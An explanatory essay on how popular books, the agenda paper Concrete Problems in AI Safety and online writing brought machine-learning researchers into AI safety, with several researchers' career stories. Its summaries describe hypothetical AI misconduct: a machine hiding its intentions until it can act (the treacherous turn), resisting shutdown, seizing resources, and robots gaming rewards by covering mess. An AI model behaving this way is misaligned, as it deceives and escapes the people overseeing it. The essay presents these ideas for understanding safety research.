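# Popular Books and Technical Agenda Papers as Routes into AI Safety for Machine-Learning Researchers

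## What the books, the agenda papers and the online writing told machine-learning researchers

AI safety is research on preventing AI systems from causing serious harm, mainly harm that nobody intended. Alignment is the part of AI safety that tries to make systems pursue what their designers or users intend. Fifteen years ago very few machine-learning researchers worked on either. Many more do now, and in their entry accounts (their own statements of what led them to the work) they repeatedly mention Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019), the technical paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Olah and colleagues, and many essays and forum posts. These texts differ a good deal in framing, which here means where they begin the case for safety work, which examples they use, how far ahead they look and what evidence they give. For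 example, *Superintelligence* discusses human extinction, while *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* uses the example of a cleaning robot.

Machine learning is a way of building software without writing its rules by hand. Engineers set up a model with many adjustable values, and a training procedure changes them in small steps until the model scores well. The formula that computes the score is the objective function. A spam filter, for instance, trains on messages people have already labelled, and its objective function penalises every wrong label.

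Reinforcement learning is for systems that have to act. An agent, meaning any program that perceives its surroundings and acts on them, takes an action, receives a number from a reward function, and then acts again. Over many rounds it learns a policy, a rule for picking actions, that maximises the expected total reward. Later rewards usually count for a little less, so the total is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is slightly below 1.

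That sum of rewards does not measure whether the agent did what the engineer wanted. Amodei and colleagues point out that learning agents have already won video games by exploiting glitches, because a glitch can earn as much reward as skilled play. Bostrom, Russell and Amodei's team all worry about this gap between the reward and the engineer's purpose, but they disagree about how bad it gets and when.

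### Powerful machines with arbitrary goals

To a machine-learning researcher in 2014, Bostrom was an outsider. He was a philosophy professor at Oxford, where he directed the Future of Humanity Institute, and his book offers arguments rather than the experiments a researcher would look for. Miles Brundage wrote in a review that, before the book, the subject had been covered mostly in conference papers, edited volumes and journalism.

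The opening chapter is more cautious than the book's reputation suggests. Bostrom declines to argue from growth curves, and he notes that the expected arrival of human-level machines has slipped by about a year per year since the 1940s. He takes the idea of an intelligence explosion from the mathematician I. J. Good, who described it in 1965. Because designing machines is intellectual work, a machine that outdid people at all intellectual work could design a better machine, which could design a better one again. Progress would therefore continue past the human level.

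The middle of the argument rests on two theses that Bostrom had set out in an earlier paper, *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A machine could be very skilled at these and have no goal except to compute more decimal places of pi. He suspects it would be easier to build than a machine with human values, because its goal is so much simpler. Bostrom grants that a machine that failed to see how pointless this goal was might count as irrational in some richer sense, or blind to moral facts, but it could still plan, and planning is what gives it influence over the world. The thesis concerns what is possible, and he warns in a footnote that it doesn't make any particular goal easy to install.

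The instrumental convergence thesis says that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones. A machine whose goal is to compute digits of pi will compute fewer if it is switched off or given a different goal, so it has a reason to prevent both. Greater intelligence, better technology and more raw material would help it compute pi, and would help just as much with making paperclips, the example that became popular. Bostrom told the interviewer for Salon's *Our weird robot apocalypse* (2014) that a paperclip-making machine might remove people early on because they could switch it off and because their bodies contain atoms it could use.

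Even an agent with a modest goal, such as making exactly 32 paperclips, can go on gathering resources forever to keep checking its count. Bostrom acknowledges that an agent may not find expansion worthwhile if it has equally powerful rivals or no easy way to expand. He also notes that the thesis predicts an agent's intermediate goals but not its particular plan.

The remaining claim is about losing control. In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from the book, Bostrom imagines decades in which driverless trucks and military drones have accidents, engineers make the systems smarter, and the accidents become rarer. Everyone sensibly concludes that smarter machines are safer. A research group then tests a much more general system in a closed environment, finds it cooperative, and lets it out. The system then stops cooperating, which Bostrom calls the treacherous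 turn, because a machine with the wrong goal has reason to behave well only while it is weak. He writes that "when dumb, smarter is safer; yet when smart, smarter is more dangerous". If the machine already has a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that nobody can stop it, the researchers can't try again.

That passage is an awkward one for an empirically minded researcher, someone who judges claims mainly by experiments on existing systems. Bostrom tells such a reader to expect reassuring experiments right up to the disaster, and the same experiments would come out reassuring if he were simply wrong. (Readers have raised plenty of other objections, at nearly every step.)

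Together, the steps amount to an existential risk, a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Bostrom concludes that people should solve the "control problem" before anybody builds the machine. His book begins with a fable in which sparrows look for an owl's egg, meaning to raise the chick as a servant, and put off working out how to tame an owl until they have one. In the interview *Letter from Utopia*, he said two of his aims were to draw attention to the risk and to make some progress on the problem himself.

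### Machines that stay unsure what people want

Stuart Russell came from within the field. He was a professor of computer science at Berkeley and had written *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* with Peter Norvig. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours introduced him on its podcast as co-author of "the most popular AI textbook". A machine-learning researcher who had never heard of the Future of Humanity Institute had quite possibly taken a course that used Russell's textbook.

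*Human Compatible* attacks a premise that runs through most of AI, which Russell calls the standard model. Engineers define intelligence as success in achieving objectives, build machines that optimise, and give them an objective. This works while machines are weak and their scope is small, but fails once they act in the world at large, because people can't state what they want completely and correctly. In his review *Russell's Human Compatible*, the economist Robin Hanson quoted Russell's bluntest statement of the danger, that machines of this kind will pursue their objective "no matter how wrong it is", resist attempts to switch them off, and take whatever resources help. The passage summarises Bostrom's convergence thesis, but Russell relies on fewer assumptions. As Scott Alexander noted in *Book Review* (2020), on his blog Slate Star Codex, the case needs machines to go on improving until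 they pass human ability, but doesn't need a sudden takeoff or swarms of tiny robots.

Russell also devotes a good part of the book to a remedy. He proposes that a machine's only objective should be to realise human preferences, and that it should start out uncertain what those preferences are and learn about them from what people do. In the interview *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, he described this uncertainty both as a plain fact and as the part of the scheme that makes it safe.

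The formal version is the assistance game, which its inventors first called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. The human knows the payoffs, and the robot tries to help while inferring them from the human's behaviour. The robot's uncertainty about the payoffs gives it a reason to leave its off switch working. Suppose it is considering an action that it gives a 60 per cent chance of being worth +10 to its owner and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. Going ahead is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and shutting itself down is worth 0. Suppose the robot instead announces the plan and leaves the off switch to the owner, who knows which case it is and will press the switch only in the bad one. This is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average, more than either of the other options.

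In general, if U is the value of the action, the expected value of max(U, 0) is never lower than the larger of 0 and the expected value of U. The advantage of deferring to the owner disappears when the robot is already certain of U, and it shrinks when the owner might press the switch by mistake. This falls short of a guarantee, but Bostrom had given his readers no mathematical result of this kind.

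The idea is hard to turn into a working system. *Book Review* retells one of Russell's difficulties, in which a robot gathers excellent evidence that a person values paperclips at 80 cents, but the person values them at 80 cents only at weekends and at 12 cents on weekdays. If the robot never allowed for that possibility, no amount of evidence will lead it to the right answer. If it allows for every possibility, it learns only what this person wanted at one minute of one night. Russell conceded that nobody had a working example of a machine that handles this.

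The tone struck Alexander most. He called *Superintelligence* "unabashedly a weird book", but could imagine his mother reading *Human Compatible* and nodding along. Russell achieves this by starting with topics that newspapers already cover, such as social media feeds, biased algorithms and self-driving cars. He traces them to systems that optimise some easily measured quantity, and only then moves to more capable machines. Alexander admired the effect but distrusted some of the material, because he thought the evidence of harm from deepfakes and algorithmic radicalisation was thin. This matters for readers who want data, because some of the present-day cases that make the argument feel familiar are disputed.

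Russell was conservative about timing. In 2019 he wrote that superintelligence was perhaps eighty years away, a longer estimate than he attributed to the typical AI researcher, though he allowed that a breakthrough could come at any time. In *If We Succeed* (2022), he still called the breakthroughs that would lead to general-purpose AI hard to predict. He didn't think a long timeline was a reason to wait. He argued that if astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would propose waiting until 2068 to start work.

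It is less clear what Russell wants from the reader. He approvingly quotes Alexander's joke that sceptics and believers both turn out to want a couple of bright people to start on the preliminary problems. Hanson objected that Russell is really asking for far more, and the text supports this objection, because Russell calls for AI to move in "a radically new direction" and give up fixed objectives altogether.

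### Five problems for a cleaning robot

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the best-known agenda paper in the field, lists research problems and invites others to work on them. Its six authors worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, so they were colleagues of the researchers they were addressing. They define accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that arises when engineers specify the wrong objective, take too little care over the learning process, or make other implementation mistakes. They mention superintelligence mainly to set it aside. Amodei and colleagues take their examples from a fictional office-cleaning robot and sort the problems it can cause by where the engineering went wrong.

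Sometimes the objective itself is wrong. A robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room will knock over a vase in its path if that is quicker. This is the problem of negative side effects. Adding a penalty for breaking the vase doesn't help much, because an office contains many other things the robot could break. Penalising all change to the room is worse, since the robot would then try to stop other people from changing anything. A better idea is to compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing, but when a robot is carrying something heavy, suddenly doing nothing may be the most destructive choice.

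A wrong objective can also lead to reward hacking, in which the system finds an easy way to score well that defeats the designers' intent. For example, a robot rewarded for an office with no visible mess may cover the mess instead of cleaning it up.

In other cases the designer has the right objective but can't consult it often enough. The cleaning robot might be judged by how happy the user would be after inspecting the office for hours, but nobody will do that thousands of times during training. Scalable oversight is the problem of getting good behaviour from limited checking. The robot ought to throw away sweet wrappers and put stray phones aside without asking about every object. The paper proposes a first experiment that needs very little equipment. Researchers would take a standard control task, such as balancing a pole, reveal the reward in a random 10 per cent of episodes, and see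 whether the agent learns nearly as fast as it would if the reward were revealed in all of them.

Finally, learning can go wrong even when the objective is right. A robot has to try things in order to improve, and safe exploration means doing so without causing serious harm, such as experimenting with mopping strategies without putting a wet mop into an electrical socket. The robot must also handle distributional shift, the difference between the conditions it trained in and those it meets later. Harsh cleaning agents that worked on a factory floor can ruin an office, and a robot that has never seen a pet might try to wash one with soap. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" says that a system in unfamiliar conditions should often perform well and should recognise when it is performing badly. Speech recognisers were a good test case in 2016 because they tended to give wrong transcriptions of noisy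 or accented speech with high confidence.

Each problem comes with an experiment of this sort, and these experiments are probably the main difference between the paper and the books. A doctoral student could start on one without having a view on superintelligence. The paper also covers future systems. Google Research's accompanying announcement, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, called the problems "minor issues today, but important to address for future systems", and the authors expected them to grow as machines became more autonomous.

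The list is still in use. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) uses the cleaning robot to explain safety, and notes that later surveys also cover monitoring and effects on society. Failures once illustrated with fictional robots now occur in working models. In *Misalignments and RL Failure Modes in the Early Stage of Superintelligence*, Yang, Yan and Wang catalogue deception and reinforcement-learning failures in current large models.

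Other agendas were circulating at the time. A 2015 open letter, signed by 8,600 people, came with a document on research priorities for "robust and beneficial" AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley, was studying very advanced systems at what the 2016 authors called a more philosophical level.

### Essays, forums and podcasts

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and LessWrong, a forum and group blog. His essays there discuss errors in human reasoning and why a powerful AI would not be friendly by default, and the readers and writers they attracted became known as the rationalist community. In a 2008 essay that Bostrom quotes, Yudkowsky describes old pulp magazine covers on which a monstrous alien carries off a woman in a torn dress. The covers assume that a creature with a wholly different evolutionary history would share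 the artist's tastes. Yudkowsky uses them to show that people project their own minds onto alien ones, and Bostrom applies the point to machines.

Discussion on LessWrong could be detailed and quarrelsome. In late 2014 the site ran a weekly reading group on *Superintelligence*. The post *Superintelligence 12* follows the group's usual format: a summary of part of a chapter, notes, possible research projects, and questions for the comments. Two commenters there disagreed about paperclip maximisers, and neither produced an experiment. One argued that people settle for what is good enough, that any sensibly designed mind would do the same, and that everybody should drop the idea of paperclip maximisers. The other replied that human minds are messy products of evolution, and that somebody writing a mind from scratch could give it a single goal.

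Wait But Why, Tim Urban's blog of long essays with stick-figure drawings, brought much of the same material to a far larger lay audience in a two-part piece in 2015. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, grew out of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and carry out the most effective ways of doing good. Its podcast with Russell covers the argument of *Human Compatible*, but the careers setting also prompts listeners to consider changing jobs in a way that neither book does.

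These sources draw on one another. Bostrom quotes Yudkowsky, LessWrong users read Bostrom's book chapter by chapter, and Russell quotes Slate Star Codex. Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, who co-wrote the 2016 paper, had already written informally about AI safety online, and Amodei and colleagues say those posts inspired parts of the paper. A researcher who credits one of these texts may also have absorbed a fair amount of another through it.

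### One failure, three tellings

The difference in framing is clearest in the case of a machine that does exactly what its objective rewards and ruins what its maker cared about.

In Bostrom's example, a machine's goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. While its abilities are limited, it can do this only in the intended way, by giving helpful answers, showing a delightful personality and earning money, and every improvement in the machine makes the sponsor happier. Then it becomes capable enough to work out that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would achieve the goal more reliably. If it can't yet get away with implanting them, it conceals the idea until it can. People often ask why such a clever machine wouldn't understand what its makers meant. *Superintelligence 12* answers, for a similar machine whose goal is to make people smile, that it would understand,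 but its goal would still be to produce smiles rather than to do what its makers meant.

Russell likes to tell the story of King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and found that his food did too. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, reported on the research centre that Russell was founding at Berkeley partly to keep AI from repeating the king's mistake. Russell compares Midas to a social media company that asks its algorithm for clicks. He argues that the algorithm can get more clicks by changing people's tastes so that their clicks are easier to predict. A machine built on Russell's principles would treat "turn everything to gold" as evidence about what the king wants, and would stop when his horror at the first golden meal gave it further evidence.

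*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes a cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess, and so closes its eyes. Simon Fraser University's course notes on the paper, *Concrete AI Safety Problems*, give an example in which the robot loses 100 points for seeing dirt and gains 120 for cleaning it up. If it loses the points once per patch of dirt, cleaning nets 20 points, while putting a bucket over its head nets 0. But the robot can also earn 20 points each time it tips out the bin and cleans up the contents, a behavior students can now read about in a textbook chapter, *Social Impact*. If the robot instead loses 100 points at every moment that dirt is in view, and each patch takes two moments to clean, cleaning nets −80 and the bucket is the better choice. Both rules reward behavior the designer didn't want, and the difference between them is easy to overlook.

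A student can program that robot and see which trick it finds, but nobody can run the same test on Bostrom's example of the sponsor, whose machine goes wrong only after it has become more capable than its testers. The Midas example falls between the two because companies do run algorithms that maximize clicks, but people disagree about how much those algorithms have changed anyone's tastes.

| | *Superintelligence* | *Human Compatible* | *Concrete Problems* | Online writing |
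|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A machine far more capable than people, with almost any goal | Fixed objectives in the AI of the day | Accidents in ordinary machine-learning systems | Errors in reasoning, or the reader's choice of career |
| Time horizon | Uncertain; possibly very fast once it begins | Perhaps eighty years, possibly much less | The present, with growing stakes | Mostly the long term |
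| Evidence offered | Philosophical argument and thought experiments | Current cases, thought experiments, some theorems | Earlier technical work, toy examples, proposed experiments | Argument, analogy, debate in comments, interviews |
| What the reader is to do | Take the risk seriously and solve control first | Rebuild AI around uncertain objectives | Run experiments on five problems | Think it through, join in, perhaps change jobs |

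## Researchers who say a book brought them in

In about 2022 an interviewer at Nonlinear, an organisation associated with effective altruism, asked eleven people how they had come to work on AI safety. The interviewer wanted more stories like the ones two researchers had told on an earlier 80,000 Hours podcast episode. The aim was career advice, so most of the results concern which mathematics to learn, how many papers to read and how to develop a sense for good research questions. Three interviewees named *Superintelligence* as a particularly strong influence on their decision to work on safety, and three named writing by 80,000 Hours.

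Scott Emmons credited both, so at most five of the eleven people singled out either one. Some of the others credited a paper or online essays. Judging by their individual stories, the three who named Bostrom's book were Emmons, Alex Turner and Stephen Casper. *Human Compatible* doesn't appear in any of the eleven stories.

The interviewees came from various organisations and subfields, but all had studied science, mathematics or engineering, and nearly all had at least started a PhD. All knew effective altruism or the rationalist community, and most were active in one or the other. One, Vael Gates, asked not to be counted as a safety researcher. Replying to the published interviews, a member of Anthropic's technical staff said that nobody on that staff had held a machine-learning PhD at the time of an earlier count. The commenter thought Anthropic was unusual, but also saw it as part of a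 shift towards more empirical work. The eleven interviewees, whose careers were mostly academic, may not reflect that shift.

The interviewer warned that the sample wasn't random and that survivorship bias, the error of judging a route only by those who completed it, could distort the picture. Three in eleven is 27 per cent, but even with a random sample of that size, the true share could be anywhere between about 6 and 61 per cent.

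The second problem, which a bigger sample of safety researchers wouldn't fix, is that the 27 per cent is an estimate of how many entrants credit the book. Judging whether the book persuades people requires knowing how many of its readers became entrants. Suppose 100 researchers joined the field over some period and 27 of them credit *Superintelligence*. Those 27 would be 9 per cent of its readers if 300 researchers had read it, but only 0.27 per cent if 10,000 had. The interviews are consistent with both cases because the interviewer didn't talk to readers who stayed out of the field.

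The interviewer also pointed out that *Superintelligence* was one of the main books on the subject when these people became interested, and might no longer be the best one to recommend. The suggested replacements were *Human Compatible* and Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem*. Somebody who wanted to read a whole book about AI risk in 2017 would quite likely have read Bostrom's, whatever its merits, so some of the credit it gets is due to its availability at the time.

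### Turner's change of supervisor

Of the three, Turner took the largest risk. He read *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long piece of fan fiction by Yudkowsky, in 2016 while still in college. That autumn, as he recalls in *Looking back on my alignment PhD* (2022), he started a PhD in artificial intelligence, working on a computational chemistry project that had nothing to do with safety. He read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2017. According to the Nonlinear interview, it convinced him that AI safety was a big problem and that he should find out whether he was suited to working on it.

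Turner had also written about the switch while he was making it, in the first half of 2018. In that account he traces nearly every recent change in his life to the Sequences, Yudkowsky's long series of essays on reasoning, and doesn't name Bostrom's book.

In January 2018 Turner had just finished the Sequences and assumed he would have to study for years before he could contribute. Then he came across a summer internship at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), Russell's research centre at Berkeley. The posting asked for a strong mathematical background and a research proposal. Turner had accepted that there was a problem only weeks earlier and had not yet read any results in AI safety. He opened the 29-page *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, picked the problem he found most interesting, and had an idea after about twenty minutes. He suspected the idea was either old or wrong, so he tried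 to refute it. When he couldn't, he wrote code and ran experiments. The results supported the idea, and it became his proposal.

Turner was still spending his working days on chemistry. Around this time he attended a workshop of the Center for Applied Rationality, which taught reasoning techniques, and told its co-founder Anna Salamon how he was preparing for safety research. She asked him, "Why are you working on molecules, then?" He found the question frightening and put off thinking about it for a week.

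He had reason to be frightened. He was a second-year student in a paid research position, and leaving it meant no promise of funding after the summer. His supervisor disagreed with him about whether anyone needed to prepare safety measures for more advanced systems. He didn't know whether any other professor would take him on, and if none did, he might have to leave the university with serious debts. So he asked for advice from friends at the workshop organisation, his university's confidential advisers and safety researchers he reached through a mailing list. He looked for intelligent people who disagreed with him. He also imagined that a year later the move had turned out to be a terrible mistake, and tried to work out why.

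In a footnote he offered some comfort to other students in his position. He pointed out that 1,273 AI researchers had endorsed a set of principles from the Future of Life Institute, and that surveyed AI researchers gave, on average, a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040. He thought good arguments should count for more than numbers of supporters, but admitted that knowing he wasn't on the fringe helped emotionally. CHAI accepted him, and he found a new supervisor who would let him work on safety. He later recalled deciding that he would "rather get expelled" than miss the internship.

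It is hard to say how much of this was Bostrom's doing. The two accounts are compatible, since the book may have persuaded Turner that the problem was serious, the essays may have given him the nerve to act on it, and the agenda paper certainly gave him something to work on. But if asked on a questionnaire for his single biggest influence, he could easily have given one answer in 2018 and another in 2022. There is much better evidence that he meant it, because people don't usually give up a funded position over an argument they only find interesting.

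Turner later set out to prove versions of Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, which he felt ought to be provable. One of the resulting papers, *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, earned a spotlight at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. A commenter on Turner's retrospective reported often sending reinforcement-learning researchers at DeepMind to the paper, because a formal conference paper worked much better for that audience than an older essay on the same idea. This is only one person's impression, but it suggests that some machine-learning researchers were more willing to consider Bostrom's thesis once it came with definitions and a proof. Turner, now a research scientist at Google DeepMind, has since come to reject much of the original argument, and in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024) he dismissed Bostrom's account of reinforcement learning as nonsense.

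### Casper and Emmons as undergraduates

Casper had much less to give up. He was a Harvard undergraduate, due to graduate in 2021, and in the summer of 2018 he was working on a bioinformatics project under the Church Lab, according to *Stephen M. Casper*, a profile for the student newspaper (Abugov and Shang, 2020). He had been interested in effective altruism since high school and was involved in the university's club.

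Casper told his story again in 2026 on Liron Shapira's podcast *Doom Debates*. He read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2018, and it persuaded him that he could do more good working on AI than in biotechnology. He "pretty quickly" cast all his plans aside and started on alignment and interpretability, the study of how trained models work internally. He also called the book "a reasonably well-trodden path" into thinking about these problems. That fits the Nonlinear count, though he mostly knows people who did enter the field.

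Casper's comparison with biotechnology shows that he was already asking which career would do the most good, a central question in effective altruism. The book changed his answer. A student who chose biology because they liked it might have read the same chapters with interest and carried on. The interviews include nobody like that, so they can't separate the book's effect from that of already asking the question.

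Bostrom's book, which contains no experiments, helped lead Casper into experimental research. By the end of 2020 he was a statistics student who mostly wrote code, and his thesis was about a type of attack on reinforcement-learning systems that could be relevant to self-driving cars. He told Abugov and Shang that he was "totally into" preventing an AI apocalypse, "but not in a creepy death cult way". Two years into his PhD at MIT, he told Effective Thesis, an organisation that helps students choose research topics, that he coded every day and worked with neural networks a lot.

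The book had less influence on where he ended up. Around 2022 and 2023, Casper came to think that weak governance was a bigger obstacle than missing technical tools. He is now an assistant professor of public policy, according to Harvard Kennedy School's *Stephen Casper*. He told Shapira that he would like researchers to stop working on aligning superintelligent systems with their creators' goals.

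Emmons had to change direction the least, because he was already a computer scientist. He had done research in network science in high school. In his first year at the University of North Carolina, he took an ethics course and became interested in utilitarianism after reading *Practical Ethics* by Peter Singer, the philosopher whose work underlies much of effective altruism. He then read *Superintelligence* and material from 80,000 Hours. He told Nonlinear that the book and the 80,000 Hours material together turned his general wish to do academic research into a wish to work on AI safety.

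He had made up his mind by January 2019, when he won a scholarship to Cambridge in his final undergraduate year. UNC-Chapel Hill (2019) announced that he had worked on machine learning for networks and on motion planning for robots, had published four papers, and would study how to align machine intelligence with human values. In The Daily Tar Heel's *Meet this UNC senior who won a scholarship* (2019), he sounded much milder than Bostrom, and a reader would not guess that a book about human extinction had influenced him. He told the student newspaper that algorithms would make more and more decisions, and he looked forward to safer transport and better drug recommendations.

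Asked later why he cares about existential safety, Emmons said in the Future of Life Institute's short profile *Scott Emmons* that COVID-19 shows how important it is to plan ahead for catastrophic risk. The pandemic began a year after he had chosen the field, so it can't be what brought him in. He was explaining why the work matters, but people often treat statements like this as accounts of how someone entered the field, and in his case that would give the wrong cause.

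The dates in all three stories are fairly well supported. Articles from the time show that Casper was in bioinformatics in the year he says he read the book, and that Emmons was committed to alignment before he began graduate school, but they can't confirm what either of them was thinking. All three might also have entered AI safety without Bostrom, since each already had some connection with the rationalist community, effective altruism, or the ideas behind them before reading the book.

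### The scarcity of accounts that name *Human Compatible*

Very few researchers have published accounts crediting *Human Compatible* with bringing them into AI safety. The clearest statement comes from a blogger who wrote in 2025 that the book had started them thinking about AI safety around 2020, though they don't mention changing jobs. They had found the book through the Slate Star Codex review. At that time AI meant superhuman chess and Go programs, and the blogger couldn't see how those could lead to a general thinker. Russell's replies to simple suggestions, such as turning the machine off, made a strong impression, but his proposed solutions "felt really theoretical". The blogger recommends the book to anyone who wants to learn about safety without what they call the doom-cult feel of LessWrong.

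Lovelace (2021), a data scientist who wrote *Human compatible book review*, is another sympathetic reader from a neighbouring field. Lovelace was open to the possibility that the work could have unintended consequences, and hoped that AI researchers would be equally open to criticism. The review also expresses the view that debate and investment along the lines Russell proposed would make a catastrophic malfunction less likely. Russell was hoping for roughly this reaction from technical readers, but it is much weaker than a decision to change fields.

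Timing explains part of the gap. *Human Compatible* came out in October 2019, according to the EA Forum's entry on the book. Turner had switched by the summer of 2018, Casper had read Bostrom that same year, and Emmons had announced his plans nine months before Russell's book appeared, so none of them could have named it as the book that brought them in. The Nonlinear interviews took place only two or three years after publication, when a student persuaded by the book would probably still have been too junior to be interviewed. Timing explains less now, because someone who read the book in its first year has had time to finish a doctorate and write about the book's influence.

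Several members of Russell's own centre, the group one would most expect to credit his book, joined him before it existed. Dylan Hadfield-Menell came to Berkeley after a master's degree in engineering at MIT, and his research turned towards safety while Russell was one of his supervisors. According to CHAI's *Spotlights*, he and his supervisors formally described cooperative inverse reinforcement learning in 2016. That idea is central to *Human Compatible*, which came out three years later. Rohin Shah started a PhD on program synthesis (getting computers to write programs automatically) and moved to the centre at the start of his fourth year. According to his biography for the podcast Machine Ethics, he moved because he was convinced that building safe, aligned AI is really important.

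Rosie Campbell, an assistant director of the centre, was previously a research engineer at the BBC, where one of her projects used machine learning to automate the coverage of live events. She recalls in the Future of Life Institute's *Rosie Campbell* that she was increasingly struck by the technology's opportunities and risks as she learnt more about it, and that she came across effective altruism and its arguments for working on AI safety around the same time.

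All three researchers who credit Bostrom also spent time at Russell's centre. Turner was an intern and later a postdoc there, and Casper was an intern. Emmons did his PhD there under Russell, according to *Scott Emmons*, a profile by MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. Hadfield-Menell worked with Turner during the 2018 internship and later supervised Casper at MIT. Russell may well have done more for recruitment by offering internships and supervision than by writing a popular book, and an account that lists only what researchers read would miss this. His talks may matter too. When a data scientist asked members of an online safety course for stories about people with similar backgrounds, one suggestion was Russell's interview on Sam Harris's podcast.

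The book's tone could be another reason. In *Book Review*, Scott Alexander pictured the mother nodding along, and she never "sits bolt upright and goes *what?*" People who change careers over a book may need a moment like that. This guess would be hard to test, because readers who change their minds gradually are also less likely to remember which book persuaded them.

Newer entrants also have far more to choose from. One person who decided to move into AI safety after 2019 began with *AI 2027*, an online scenario of how the technology and its geopolitics might develop, and was already worried before turning to books, a course and research papers.

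### Students and working experimentalists

The people who credit *Superintelligence* were nearly all students when they read it. Casper and Emmons were undergraduates. Turner, the furthest along, was in the first year or so of a doctorate. None of them had an established research programme in machine learning to give up.

The other Nonlinear interviews allow a rough check. Three of the eleven interviewees had worked in industry before they turned to safety: John Wentworth as a data scientist for five years, William Saunders at Google, and Ondrej Bajgar at IBM Watson. None of them named the book, but three of the other eight did. This would be expected if books mainly influence students, but if the three mentions were distributed at random among the eleven people, none would fall in the industry group about a third of the time. Young people also change direction more often than their seniors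 for many reasons, so the converts' youth is weak evidence about books in particular.

Reading *Superintelligence* as a student didn't guarantee a move into AI safety, either. Roman, in *AI Safety Alignment*, describes reading it in 2016 as an undergraduate in physics and mathematics who had taken a single machine-learning course. He thought it "brilliant and important", but he saw himself as a theoretical physicist and didn't believe he could work on the problem. Three years later, as a graduate student, he read Yudkowsky's essays and moved to a supervisor who was taking up machine learning. In 2021, when he had written about five papers, he read *The Alignment Problem* and his interest came back. He was struck that the ideas had become popular and had immediate uses in areas such as fairness and interpretability. He had been persuaded of the problem's importance in 2016, but he didn't act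 on it until 2021, when he had the skills and could see work that needed them.

A mathematician who had moved into alignment gave similar weight to both. When another mathematician asked him how to get into the field, he put *Superintelligence* at the top of his reading list, followed by a standard textbook on reinforcement learning to show what machine-learning researchers "actually do all day". This advice suits a newcomer from mathematics, but a working experimentalist already knows the textbook and needs a reason to leave their current research.

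Alex Irpan, also an experimentalist, had spent eight years on Google's robotics team when he moved to Google DeepMind's safety team in 2024. He explained the move at some length in *Switching to AI Safety* and did not credit any book. (The well-known deep-learning researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton were even further along in their careers when they voiced their fears publicly in 2023.) Irpan wanted a change, preferred agents to hardware, and expected capable software agents to arrive before capable robots. He was also worried about safety, starting from problems that people who train models encounter. Their systems often optimise something slightly different from what they want, and fail on cases nobody thought to test. At present they cope by watching closely, but he doubted that this would keep working for systems that are better than people or that produce millions of outputs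 a second.

He also accepts instrumental convergence, one of Bostrom's main theses, and puts the chance of AI wrecking everything at around 2 per cent, which he considers high enough to deserve attention. He had plenty of chances to act on these views sooner, having gone through what he calls an effective altruism phase from about 2015 to 2018 and read some of the online writing, but the research on offer had put him off. In the early 2010s, as he remembers it, safety work was about idealised agents and bounded Turing machines, and although he enjoyed that kind of theory, he was "quite pessimistic any of it would matter". By 2024 there was a lot of safety work that wasn't theoretical, and he thought it suited his skills better.

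## Researchers who credit technical papers or failures they saw in their own work

When Irpan moved to safety in 2024, he could join plenty of existing experimental work. Dario Amodei had similar worries about a decade earlier, when there was much less such work, and wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* partly to fill that gap. Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, had trained as a physicist and worked on speech recognition at Baidu, the Chinese internet company, before moving to Google.

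In August 2016, two months after the paper came out, Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, asked Amodei how he had become interested in safety. According to Ariel Conn's *Transcript* (2016), a podcast for the Future of Life Institute, Amodei first talked about speech recognition. A recogniser trained on unaccented American speakers with no background noise could be almost as good as a human listener, but it did terribly on accented or noisy speech. His worry grew at Google, whose photo software labelled people of colour as gorillas. Amodei blamed both the classifier and its training data, and pointed out that the network had no information that the label was offensive.

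He then became interested in reinforcement learning, which people were starting to use to control physical equipment, including the power in Google's data centres. He thought most of the possible accidents would be mundane, but that the stakes would rise as the systems became more powerful.

Amodei had also known the work of Bostrom and Yudkowsky for a while. He told Baum he found it "quite thought provoking", but he thought researchers studying how machine learning goes wrong should, for now, stick to the kinds of systems people had built. He expected this to prepare them better for stranger cases if any came up later.

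So he looked at what machine-learning researchers had already written. He found papers on most of the problems he had in mind, but they were scattered across largely unrelated areas, often dealt with one application, and in many cases were older than the recent advances in neural networks. At the other extreme was what he called visionary thinking about the far future. He saw a "middle space" between the two, where people could think carefully and concretely about systems that engineers were building or would probably build within a few years, and draw general lessons about how they fail. The paper would review the scattered work and set out what to do next.

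One experiment that Amodei and colleagues propose is close to the work he did in his old job. Researchers would train a speech recogniser on a standard dataset and try to make it well calibrated on noisy and accented recordings, so that when it is 90 per cent confident it is right about 90 per cent of the time. They would have to do this without making it worse on the original data.

### Building support at Google Brain

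Chris Olah, the paper's other main author, similarly wrote in Google Research's 2016 announcement that most earlier discussion had been "very hypothetical and speculative", and that it was essential to ground people's concerns in real machine-learning research.

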